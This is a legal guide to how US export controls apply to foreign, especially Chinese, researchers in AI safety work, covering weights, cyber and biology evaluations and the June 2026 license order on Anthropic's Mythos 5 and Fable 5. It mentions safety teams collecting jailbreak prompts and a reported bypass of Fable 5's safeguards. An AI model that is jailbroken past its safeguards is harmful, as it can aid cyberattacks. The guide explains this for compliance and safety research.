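Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from someone's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A manager who hears about the plan therefore can't protect the company by changing the subject.

General Prohibition Seven can apply even to material outside the EAR. It restricts what Americans and other "US persons" do, including services under a contract or as employees. Without a license, an American engineer may not knowingly help anyone develop chemical or biological weapons, even if he uses only published papers. The prohibition also covers knowingly supporting Chinese military-intelligence organizations.

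Commerce can also require a license by letter, as it did for Anthropic in June 2026 under § 744.22.

### Example: a memo on detecting deception

An interpretability team has trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is lying. The team's memo gives the probe's accuracy, the part of the model it reads and instructions for building the training data, with the code attached. The company wants to keep the method from competitors. A Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, who has never held residency elsewhere, asks to read the memo.

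1. **Is it subject to the EAR?** The company has not published the memo and doesn't intend to, so the exclusions for published work and fundamental research do not apply. The instructions for building the probe are probably technology and the code is software, so the company treats the whole memo as subject to the EAR.
2. **Has the company released it?** It will have done so once she reads it.
3. **To which country?** China, which is her only citizenship and residency.
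4. **How is it classified?** The memo mentions that the model ran on advanced chips, but it has no information about designing or making them, so 3E001 does not fit. The model is not a listed item, so there is no technology entry for studying it. The company should also look through the training data. A collection of lies might include a model's false answers about nerve agents alongside the correct ones, and the correct ones need a separate check. If the data contains only lies about things like geography and card games, the memo is EAR99.
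5. **Does a license requirement apply?** None based on the list does. The company confirms that she is not on a restricted-party list, that it knows of no prohibited use, and that Commerce has not sent it a letter covering such work.
6. **Does a license exception apply?** The company doesn't need one.

She can read the memo. Emailing it to a co-author at a university in Beijing would be an actual export to China, but the memo would still be EAR99, so the company would ordinarily not need a license unless the university is on the Entity List or the company knows of some other problem. The company's lawyers may still object, but probably because the memo is a trade secret.

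### Example: the weights of an unreleased model

The same company has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations but has not released it. The model is more capable than any open one. Three Chinese citizens want to study how it represents false statements. One has been a permanent employee for two years, another is a summer intern, and the third is a visiting professor employed by an American university.

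The company assumes, as most lawyers do, that weights are technology. It keeps the weights secret, so the exclusion for published material does not apply and they are subject to the EAR.

The company should treat copying the weights to someone's machine as a deemed export, but it can let the three researchers submit experiments to its own servers instead. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long held that letting foreign users run software hosted on an American server is not an export, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. BIS took that view of ordinary commercial software, before anyone asked it about models that write technical answers of their own. The view therefore supports letting the researchers run a fixed test better than it supports letting them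 ask unlimited questions of a model with its safeguards off.

**Country.** All three releases would be exports to China.

The classification of the weights depends on the date. In August 2026 they matched ECCN 4E091 because the model was closed, above the computing threshold and stronger than any open model. That entry has not existed since November 19. The weights contain no design information for a listed chip, so they are now EAR99 unless another entry fits.

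Under the text in force in August, the permanent employee was exempt, but the company needed a license to give the intern or the professor a copy. BIS had said it would not enforce that requirement. In December 2026, the company needs no license under the list for any of the three.

In August, the license exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would not have covered the intern or the professor, because China is under a US arms embargo. In December, the company does not need an exception.

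The company checks all three, and any organization the professor is doing the work for, against the restricted-party lists. It must also confirm that Commerce has not sent it a letter about this model. Such a letter could require a license even for the permanent employee, who was exempt when BIS still listed the weights.

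## Safety work that can need a license

An American AI company is most likely to need a license for a Chinese employee who helps test a model for dangerous abilities. These tests involve subjects such as pathogens, toxic chemicals and ways into computer networks, many of which have entries on the Commerce Control List. Someone also has to read the model's answers closely enough to judge whether they would work. Alignment research, by contrast, is about the model itself. The list's one entry for general-purpose models, ECCN 4E091, covered only their weights, and BIS removed it in November 2026.

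Whether a company needs a license to include a Chinese national in safety testing depends on the subject. A license exception usually lets her take part in cyber tests. BIS offers no similar exception for know-how about making listed pathogens and toxins, so a biology test is more likely to require a license application. Information about nuclear weapons and military systems mostly falls under other agencies' rules, which keep Chinese nationals out almost entirely.

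### Cyberattack tools

Two entries in *The Commerce Control List*, in the eCFR, matter most. ECCN 4D004 covers software designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software". ECCN 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software, and for developing, producing or using the software in 4D004. BIS controls both for national security and requires a license for China unless an exception applies.

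Intrusion software is, broadly, software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections, according to the legal summary *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*. Evaluators constantly use debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, but these are not intrusion software, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

BIS does not control intrusion software itself. *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (BIS, 2022) confirms that these entries do not cover exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, even if the exploits are unpublished. The entries also do not cover information about the discovery of a flaw. If a model finds a bug in a web browser and writes an exploit for it, a Chinese colleague can ordinarily see both without a license. But if the model's output also includes an explanation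 of a new, unpublished method of building exploits that get past a browser's defenses, that explanation may be technology under 4E001.

BIS's original proposal, in the Federal Register (2015), was much broader. It counted proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers as technology for developing intrusion software, so almost any unpublished cyber evaluation might have needed a license. BIS received more than 300 comments, and many objected that the rule would hinder legitimate security work, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The US then renegotiated the controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export restrictions. BIS adopted the narrower entries in October 2021 and settled the terms of the accompanying license exception in *Information Security Controls* (2022).

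#### Disclosing flaws and responding to attacks

One result of the renegotiation was a note excluding from 4E001 any technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", as BIS explained when it adopted the entries. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means giving the people dealing with an attack the information they need. BIS expects that technology shared for either purpose would usually be EAR99.

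The people responsible for a fix can include software developers, a company's own security staff and organizers of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Sharing general research with someone who has no such responsibility doesn't qualify. An AI evaluation team can't assume that the exclusion covers its internal discussions, because its job is to measure the model and it may not be responsible for fixing the flaws it finds.

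The exclusion also covers only technology, so a company needs a license or a license exception to share 4D004 software, even while disclosing a flaw.

#### License Exception ACE

The relevant exception, *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* (§ 740.22 in the eCFR), is far broader for a Chinese engineer in California than for a private company in Shanghai.

*Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Law360, 2022) describes ACE's restrictions for nearly 40 countries, including China, as "a complex series of limitations and conditions". An American company generally can't use ACE to send intrusion tools to a private recipient located in China, with exceptions for disclosure, incident response and certain recipients such as banks, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies. But § 740.22(c)(4)(iii) exempts deemed exports from this restriction, so the engineer can receive the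 tools without fitting any of those categories, even if she isn't a permanent employee. Just Security's general point that license exceptions do not help Chinese nationals therefore does not hold for cyber tools.

ACE does not cover a Chinese "government end user," even one inside the United States. The term includes government-run research institutes, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and telecommunications companies in which a government owns at least 25 percent of the voting shares. A visiting researcher who still works for a Chinese state laboratory would probably need a license, but a Chinese citizen who works only for the American company ordinarily would not.

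In one BIS example, a security expert trains a business partner's staff in a country such as China. License Exception ACE lets the expert share controlled material with the partner's own security team without a license. The expert needs a license to share it with government officials who attend, or with technical experts the officials bring who consult for the government.

The other main limit concerns what people will do with the tools. A company can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use them on a computer system without the owner's permission. Tests on the company's own machines are fine. (Section 740.22(a) refers readers to paragraph (c)(4) for this restriction, but it is actually in (c)(5).)

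#### Models that write exploits

BIS wrote these entries for conventional hacking tools, and it is unclear how they apply to an AI model. A general-purpose model is probably not "specially designed" to generate intrusion software merely because it can. But 4D004 also covers software modified for that purpose, and evaluators sometimes retrain a model, or add software around it, to find out the most it could do. The added software is more likely to fall under 4D004, since its whole purpose may be to have the model produce exploits and launch them at a target. Even if these entries apply, ACE would ordinarily allow a Chinese member of the team access without a license.

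Safety teams also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards. BIS's guidance discusses jailbreaking only for phones. A prompt is ordinary text, so it probably isn't intrusion software, meaning software for defeating a computer's protections. Even if it were, BIS would not control the prompt itself, for the same reason it does not control exploits. It would then control a program that generates such prompts automatically, because 4D004 covers tools for generating intrusion software.

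### Biology and chemistry

BIS controls certain pathogens, toxins and chemicals, and also the know-how for making them. ECCN 1E001 includes technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins, their listed genetic elements, and precursors, which are chemicals used to make chemical weapons. ECCN 1E351 covers technology for disposing of these materials, and 1E350 covers technology for plants that make the precursors.

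Under BIS's *Control Policy* (Part 742), companies need a license to export this technology to any country outside the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological items and does not include China. For two of the toxins, BIS requires a license even for Canada and Britain. But production technology for a few other toxic chemicals, covered by ECCN 1E355, needs a license only for countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has joined.

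Section 742.2, which sets out these requirements, lacks the deemed-export exclusion that applies to advanced chips. If an unpublished test transcript contains technology for producing a listed pathogen, the company needs a license before a Chinese tester reads it. BIS decides such applications case by case and refuses them if the export would contribute materially to chemical or biological weapons. For China, BIS also applies its separate national security policy.

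#### Which answers are controlled

These entries cover making or disposing of the materials, or building the plants. They do not cover a model's account of a disease's symptoms or history, or a general warning that a chemical is poisonous, but they might cover practical advice. For precursor plants, the technology that BIS controls includes training staff and "consultation on specific problems", which is close to what a tester requests when she asks a model to troubleshoot a process that has gone wrong.

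Some entries also cover equipment and software. For example, BIS controls software for certain DNA synthesizers if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A company that connects a model to such a machine should check the software and its documentation separately.

Much of a model's information on these subjects comes from textbooks and papers. Published information and material that universities teach in their catalog courses are outside the EAR. If a model only repeats a published account, the tester has probably not received anything subject to the EAR, even if the company keeps the transcript secret.

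It can be hard to tell whether a model has only repeated published information. It may combine published steps into an unpublished procedure, or suggest a fix for a problem that the literature does not discuss. If the result is specific enough to help someone produce a listed agent, it may be new technology under 1E001. A literature search can show that an answer is already public, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the answer is new.

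Wrong answers are less of a concern, because nobody needs false information to produce anything. But a tester may not know that an answer is wrong until an expert has checked it, and the expert's notes can be more sensitive than the transcript. Noting that the model failed is harmless, but if the expert writes down what would have worked, that correction could be controlled. The same applies to answer keys that specialists write for the test.

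It is also debatable whether the company "releases" anything when a tester asks a question and the model generates a new answer, since no colleague has told her anything. But she is reading the output of the company's system, so the company should treat an answer containing controlled information as a release. Just Security's example of a deemed export during a misuse test rests on the same assumption. The company could need the license before the session begins, because neither it nor the tester can know exactly what the model will produce.

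Companies may also have to recheck old transcripts when the list changes. When BIS added 24 precursors, the related technology came under control at the same time, because 1E001, 1E350 and 1E351 refer to whatever chemicals are on the list.

### Nuclear and military information

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not regulate items that certain other departments exclusively control. These items are "not subject to the EAR", so EAR license exceptions do not apply to them. The other departments' rules are usually stricter.

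#### Nuclear technology

The Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, under 10 CFR Part 810. These controls also apply when a company shares the technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The department has approved many transfers to a list of countries in advance, but China is not on that list, so a company would ordinarily need the department's specific authorization before showing this technology to a Chinese employee.

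BIS keeps some nuclear-related items on its own list, including equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. Its general policy is to give license applications for China extended review or deny them when the items would contribute directly and significantly to nuclear weapons.

Restricted Data is a category of classified information under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified. Other information becomes classified when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists. The government has long held that this includes information private people work out for themselves. On that view, a model could generate Restricted Data from public sources, though courts have hardly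 tested the idea.

A company running a nuclear evaluation needs to know whether its model's answers about weapons are correct, but the people who can judge them may not be allowed to tell anyone who lacks a security clearance. The company can instead have government scientists run the test in a classified setting and tell it only what it is cleared to know.

Chinese nationals can't take part in the classified portion. The government grants security clearances only to US citizens and rarely gives anyone else even limited access. This also excludes Chinese citizens with green cards, although they are not foreign persons under the EAR.

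#### Weapons and military cyber tools

The State Department's arms-export rules apply to items on the US Munitions List and related technical data. Two categories on the list are particularly relevant to AI evaluations. Category XI(b) can cover military cyberattack tools, and Category XIV covers chemical and biological agents. The department's policy is to deny licenses for China, which also affects former Chinese citizens.

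BIS warns in its guidance on the cyber entries that an exploit that is EAR99 when used in an ordinary commercial test may be a defense article if someone develops it for military operations. The arms-export rules then take precedence.

Defensive work can fall under the same rules. For example, Category XIV covers technical data directly related to certain equipment for detecting chemical or biological agents if the Defense Department funded the equipment's algorithms or reference data. A safety team that improves such a system for the Defense Department can't assume its work is unrestricted just because it is meant to protect people. The company should check a project's funding as well as its subject.

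### Encryption and secure chips

ECCN 5E002 covers technology for developing, producing or using encryption products. A note to the entry extends it to technical data from evaluating how a product implements its security features. Unpublished notes on a weakness in an encryption product may therefore be controlled, even though BIS does not control information about discovering an ordinary software flaw.

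Under License Exception ENC, in § 740.17, a US company can usually share encryption source code and technology with foreign employees, interns and individual contractors, including Chinese nationals, without a license. The sharing must be for internal purposes, which include developing new products. A visiting professor employed by a university does not clearly belong to any of these groups, so ENC is narrower than ACE in this respect.

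Under BIS's *License Exceptions* (Part 740), ENC has much the same restriction as ACE on unauthorized use. A company can't rely on ENC to share code-breaking or network-penetration tools, including through a deemed export, if it knows that someone will use them on a system without the owner's permission.

The ENC and ACE exceptions are easy to mix up. Many commercial tools for testing network security encrypt their own traffic or crack passwords, and BIS classifies these as encryption items, not under 4D004. If a team removes the encryption code and shares the remaining source code separately, that code may fall under the cyber entries. A company may therefore need to rely on ENC for the encryption code and ACE for the rest.

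License Exception ENC may not cover the technology for some AI safety hardware. For example, a company might design an advanced AI chip that keeps an encrypted record of training runs so that inspectors can later check what the chip was used for. If the encryption function puts the chip in ECCN 5A002, and the chip also exceeds the performance limits in 3A090, its encryption technology falls in a special part of 5E002. As of December 2025, § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) allowed only a few license exceptions for exports of this technology to China, and ENC was not one of them.

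The deemed-export exclusion for advanced chips removes only a regional-stability license requirement, but BIS also controls 5E002 technology for national security and encryption reasons. A Chinese engineer might therefore need a license to read the unpublished design of the encrypted record, even if she can read most of the other chip documents without one. BIS may well not have intended this, and it has amended its chip rules since December 2025, so a company should check the current text or ask BIS.

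Not every entry on the list requires a license for China. ECCN 4D993 covers some software for mathematically checking programs of more than 500,000 instructions, and a safety team might conceivably write such software. BIS controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons, and those controls do not require a license for China.

### Example: testing whether a model can find software flaws

An AI company wants to know whether its unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in software. Four researchers run the model against copies of commercial and open-source programs on the company's own machines. One is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa who works only for the company and is not acting for any government. The company plans to publish a short summary and keep the rest secret.

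The table shows which outputs the company should check before she sees them.

| Output | Check it? | Likely result for her |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates and rankings | No | Too general to be technology |
| Summary for publication | No | Outside the EAR if all of it is meant for publication |
| Descriptions of flaws in ordinary programs | No | No license |
| Exploit code | Only for a military purpose or funding | No license if the exploit is EAR99 |
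| Unpublished methods for building exploits | Yes | Possibly 4E001, but ACE covers her |
| Source code of the software that launches the attacks | Yes | Possibly 4D004 or an encryption entry, but ACE or ENC covers her |
| Analysis of flaws in encryption products | Yes | Possibly 5E002, but ENC covers her |

Full transcripts take the most work because a single session might include hours of harmless reading, a working exploit and a method that somebody could reuse against other programs. For her, the company can treat a whole transcript as controlled instead of sorting it line by line. It can then rely on ACE, with ENC for any encryption technology, as long as it has checked that the conditions are met and that nothing in the transcript falls under the arms-export rules.

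The company has even less to check if she only runs the launching software and has no access to its source code, because the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled code. BIS has also said that running security-testing software from a US server is not an export. However, she may still see controlled technology in the results.

The team will probably also want to tell the programs' developers about the flaws. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure covers explaining to a developer in China how an exploit works so that the developer can fix the program. Sending the launching software as well would require ACE, which would not cover a state-run developer.

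If a visiting researcher from a Chinese state laboratory then asks to join, he can see the success rates, the ordinary flaws and the EAR99 exploits, provided that his laboratory is not on a restricted-party list. ACE does not cover him, so the company would need a license to show him any method that falls under 4E001. It would therefore have to sort the transcripts before sharing them with him, which it did not have to do for its own employee.

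Sorting also matters if the Chinese employee wants to email a transcript to a friend at a private security firm in Shanghai. That would be an actual export, so the deemed-export exemption would not apply. The employee would need a license to send any technology that falls under 4E001, unless the friend is responsible for fixing one of the flaws or another part of ACE applies.

If a teammate proposes trying the exploits on a stranger's live server, neither ACE nor ENC would cover sharing the controlled tools for that purpose. The company would then need a license to share them with a British team member as well.

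## The June 2026 license order on Anthropic's models

Commerce can impose a license requirement on a company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without changing the control list. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic one for two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and lasted 18 days.

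Mythos 5 is the model underlying Fable 5, and Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos line. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, is essentially Mythos with added safeguards, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's guide *License to model* (2026). The safeguards are meant to stop customers from using the model for cyberattacks, among other things.

### The three letters

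Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's first letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get an individual license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter expressly covered deemed exports. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters story in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

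The order covered any "foreign person", a narrower term than the "foreign nationals" in most press accounts, so Anthropic did not need a license to let a Chinese employee with a green card work with either model.

Anthropic turned both models off for all customers that night, including Americans, and left its other models running. Mayer Brown notes that the company could not block only foreign persons at short notice. A source told Fortune that the government had given the company 90 minutes (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

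Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, after two weeks of talks. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, to those organizations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the exemption and reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the approved organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

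The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, a Chinese employee of Anthropic could use the more dangerous model without a license but needed one for Fable 5, the version with safeguards. Foreign staff trying to repair those safeguards would still have needed a license to work on Fable 5.

The third letter, dated June 30, withdrew the whole requirement, again expressly including deemed exports. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving either model (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane). Customers regained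 access to Fable 5 on July 1.

| Who receives the model | June 12 to 26 | June 26 to 30 | After June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign employees, Mythos 5 | License | No license | No license |
| Foreign employees of listed organizations, Mythos 5 | License | No license | No license |
| All other foreign persons, Mythos 5 | License | License | No license |
| Any foreign person, Fable 5 | License | License | No license |

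### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He did not explain in the letter how they would do so or what they would use the models for.

Officials gave the press a more specific reason. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that another company had found a way past the models' safeguards. Several outlets identified the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps for a few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

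A third reason concerned China. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits 'partly' due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) reports that a source told the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. The claim rests on one unnamed source. The published parts of the letters do not mention such a group, and no one publicly accused a Chinese employee of wrongdoing.

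Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no model's safeguards are perfect, so the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

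The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to hold the models back. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest account of the order's basis at a House hearing in July. When a member asked about a reported call from Amazon's chief executive, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce has not published an evaluation of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 that would let outsiders judge who was right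 about the bypass.

### The two legal grounds

Commerce has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to require licenses for particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic named no customer and covered all foreigners. Lutnick cited two sources of authority for it.

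#### Emerging technology: 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)

The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging and foundational technologies. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". That wording closely matches an is-informed letter. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

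The difficulty is that under 50 U.S.C. § 4817, Commerce may control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which calls for a process involving several departments and a period for public comment. The departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would work, and how they would affect its development in the United States.

Anthropic released Fable 5 only three days before the letter, so nobody could have run that process for it. Commerce could argue that the government had already flagged AI in general as an emerging technology, or that "interim" controls are meant for cases too urgent to wait. But the section allows interim controls on technology that the process has identified, and does not mention using them in place of the process.

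Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this on June 18. In Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had gone through the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. (They cite § 4817(b)(2)(B) for the requirement, but it is in subsection (a).)

Kessler told the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not need to sign off on is-informed letters. He seems right about how BIS normally sends such letters, and nothing in § 744.22 calls for a review either. His explanation doesn't answer the objection to the first ground, because Congress wrote the interagency process for that ground into the statute.

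What Commerce did also does not fit easily with § 4817(b)(2)(C). Once a technology has been identified, that provision obliges Commerce, at a minimum, to require a license for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, unless an exception applies. Yet the June 26 letter exempted all of Anthropic's foreign employees without treating Chinese nationals differently, and the June 30 letter removed the license requirement for all countries, including China. Either Commerce was relying on an exception that it did not name, or it did not regard the models as identified technology.

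The other is (b)(4)(A), which forbids Commerce to use this power on anything described in § 1702(b), a provision of sanctions law that protects "informational materials". Section 4817 therefore applies that protection to controls on emerging technology, though Harvard Law Review calls it a limit on sanctions that the EAR lack, which may be true of most of the EAR. No court has decided whether a model, or the text it produces, is informational material.

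#### Military intelligence: § 744.22(b)

The second ground, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, avoids most of these problems. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" of anything subject to the EAR, even if the item is not on the control list. BIS only has to find an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with a military intelligence organization, or in a military-intelligence use, in a covered country. The covered countries include Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

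This list covers only a few countries, but Lutnick's license requirement applied worldwide, including to Canadians and Koreans. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds is unprecedented.

Commerce has a partial answer in the wording. The countries in § 744.22(b) are where the military-intelligence use or organization is located, which need not be where the item goes first. If BIS thinks a distributor in Dubai will pass an item on to Russian military intelligence, it can require a license for the sale to Dubai. A model that anyone can reach over the internet might be diverted from almost anywhere. Still, it is hard to describe every export of a product to every foreigner as "specific exports".

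The regulation also defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of a military intelligence organization. Some cyberattack tools are on the US Munitions List, so an intelligence service that used Mythos 5 to build one of these could meet the definition. Using the model to summarize intercepted emails probably would not. But BIS can also act on the risk that an item will go to a military intelligence organization, regardless of how the organization would use it.

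For staff, the most important part of § 744.22 may be its licensing policy. BIS reviews applications under the section with a presumption of denial, and the only license exception available is for certain US government activities. On paper, that presumption would have applied to applications for both a Chinese interpretability researcher and her British colleague. Anthropic would also have had to include everything it knew about the military-intelligence use or user involved, but for an ordinary employee it would have had nothing to report.

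### Is using a model a release?

Both grounds allow Commerce to control exports, but neither expands what counts as an export. When a person types a question into a chatbot and reads the reply, the model stays on the company's servers, so it is not obvious that the company has exported the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability without possession of the technology.

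BIS had answered similar questions three times before in advisory opinions. Those opinions were still on its website in June, and Mayer Brown says companies rely on them widely.

In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered a company that rented out computing power. It concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the company did not send customers any goods, software or technology. The company therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS added that sending a customer unpublished manuals or instructions could be an export of technology. It also said that a company could not knowingly provide computing power for missiles or for chemical and biological weapons, because separate rules restrict what Americans may do to help with them.

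In the second opinion, from 2011, BIS found that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licenses for the foreign IT administrators who serviced and maintained its systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013). A foreign engineer who keeps Anthropic's servers running is in much the same position, but a foreign researcher who studies the model weights is not, because her job is to study the technology itself.

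The third was about customers who run a program on an American server without downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that this involved no export of software, even if the program was encryption software and the user was a foreign government. But it added that "there may be export of technology" in such a case.

These opinions make it difficult to treat every use of Fable 5 as an export of Fable 5, but they do not settle the question, because BIS was addressing specific facts and had ordinary computing in mind. In 2009, customers supplied the data and the provider could not see what they ran. Anthropic, however, built the program that writes the answers, and an answer can contain know-how the customer did not have before.

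A Harvard Law Review essay reaches a similar conclusion from the regulations themselves. Fable users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code, so the essay considers it a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the model to them. The essay makes an exception for "Anthropic employees who directly use model weights".

The essay also suggests Anthropic could argue that the EAR exclude software it has already made widely available. This defense looks weaker because people all over the world could use Fable 5, but they could not get a copy of it and pass it on, and the exclusion for published software requires that they be able to.

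#### The government's best case

Commerce's position is strongest if it relies on the model's output and drops the idea that every use exports the whole model. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user an unpublished method for building intrusion software, Anthropic would have released that method to the user, much as if an engineer had explained it over the phone. BIS left this possibility open in 2014. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such answers and called the legal framework for the order at least plausible on its face.

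The rest of the argument is that Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign and, in the government's view, could not reliably stop the model from giving dangerous answers. If Anthropic could screen neither users nor answers, requiring a license for the whole model was the only control that would have worked that weekend. Whether that justified a blanket ban depends on how good the safeguards were, which the two sides disputed.

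This is a reasonable argument for some order, but not for the one Lutnick wrote. His letter required licenses for the models and did not mention particular answers, nor did he identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop. Also, an answer that the model has not yet written offers at most potential access to technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

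Commerce could also cite distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, selling access to the model starts to resemble selling the model.

Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from a compiled program to its source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving someone in the United States the compiled program as a deemed export. The possibility of laborious copying should therefore not turn access into a release either. The analogy works well for foreign persons inside the country but less well for customers abroad, because sending a compiled program overseas is an export. Distillation also takes a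 great many queries, so the risk of it would more easily justify limiting heavy users than banning someone who asks a few questions a day.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill would have been unnecessary if the EAR already covered such access, so Congress seems to have doubted that BIS had this power.

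#### Employees are a different case

The arguments about customers largely reverse for Anthropic's own staff. It is easier to show that a researcher has received an export than that a customer has, because some staff handle the weights directly and most lawyers regard weights as technology. If the weights were object code, the letter could not have required a license to copy them to a foreign employee in California.

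The finding of risk is harder to defend for employees than for customers. Anthropic may not know who is using its models over the internet, but it knows who its employees are, can check their backgrounds and can record what they do with a model. A general fear that foreign spies might reach a public product does not justify cutting off a Canadian engineer in San Francisco from a model she helped build. The June 26 letter suggests that Commerce came to see this difference, since Anthropic's foreign staff were among the first people it exempted.

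### The effect on research inside Anthropic

Very little is publicly known about how the order affected Anthropic's research. The company confirmed that the order covered its foreign employees and that it was complying. It has not said how many people were affected, whether it also shut off the models internally for American staff, or which projects stopped.

Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein warned about shutting out the researchers who could fix the problem. He also warned that a lasting control would make foreign talent harder to hire. Both warnings were predictions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a similar warning about friction in teams that depend on non-US citizens, but that warning concerns technology and cybersecurity companies in general.

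Suppose a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa was studying deception in Mythos 5 at Anthropic. Under the letters, the company needed a license from the evening of June 12 to give her a copy of the weights. On Commerce's reading, it also needed one to let her send the model a question. A day earlier, she could have run the same experiment on the company's servers without it counting as an export.

She could still work on Anthropic's other models. She could probably also read a colleague's memo about Mythos 5, because the license requirement applied to "the Mythos or Fable models", not to written findings about them. A memo that was EAR99 on June 11 was still EAR99 on June 13. The order therefore restricted new experiments much more than access to existing unpublished research. Transcripts of the model's answers are a harder case, since Commerce might have argued that sharing a large number of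 them indirectly gave her the model's abilities.

On June 26 she could return to Mythos 5. Lutnick exempted "foreign national employees" without requiring them to be permanent, so a new hire or a summer intern on the payroll would seem to qualify. A visiting professor employed by a university would not, unless the university was on the list of approved organizations.

#### Comparison with the 2025 rule on weights

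The June 12 letter exempted nobody, unlike the Biden administration's 2025 control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, which exempted permanent and regular employees of American companies. That exemption was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote the letter, but it did not help Anthropic because he relied on other legal authority.

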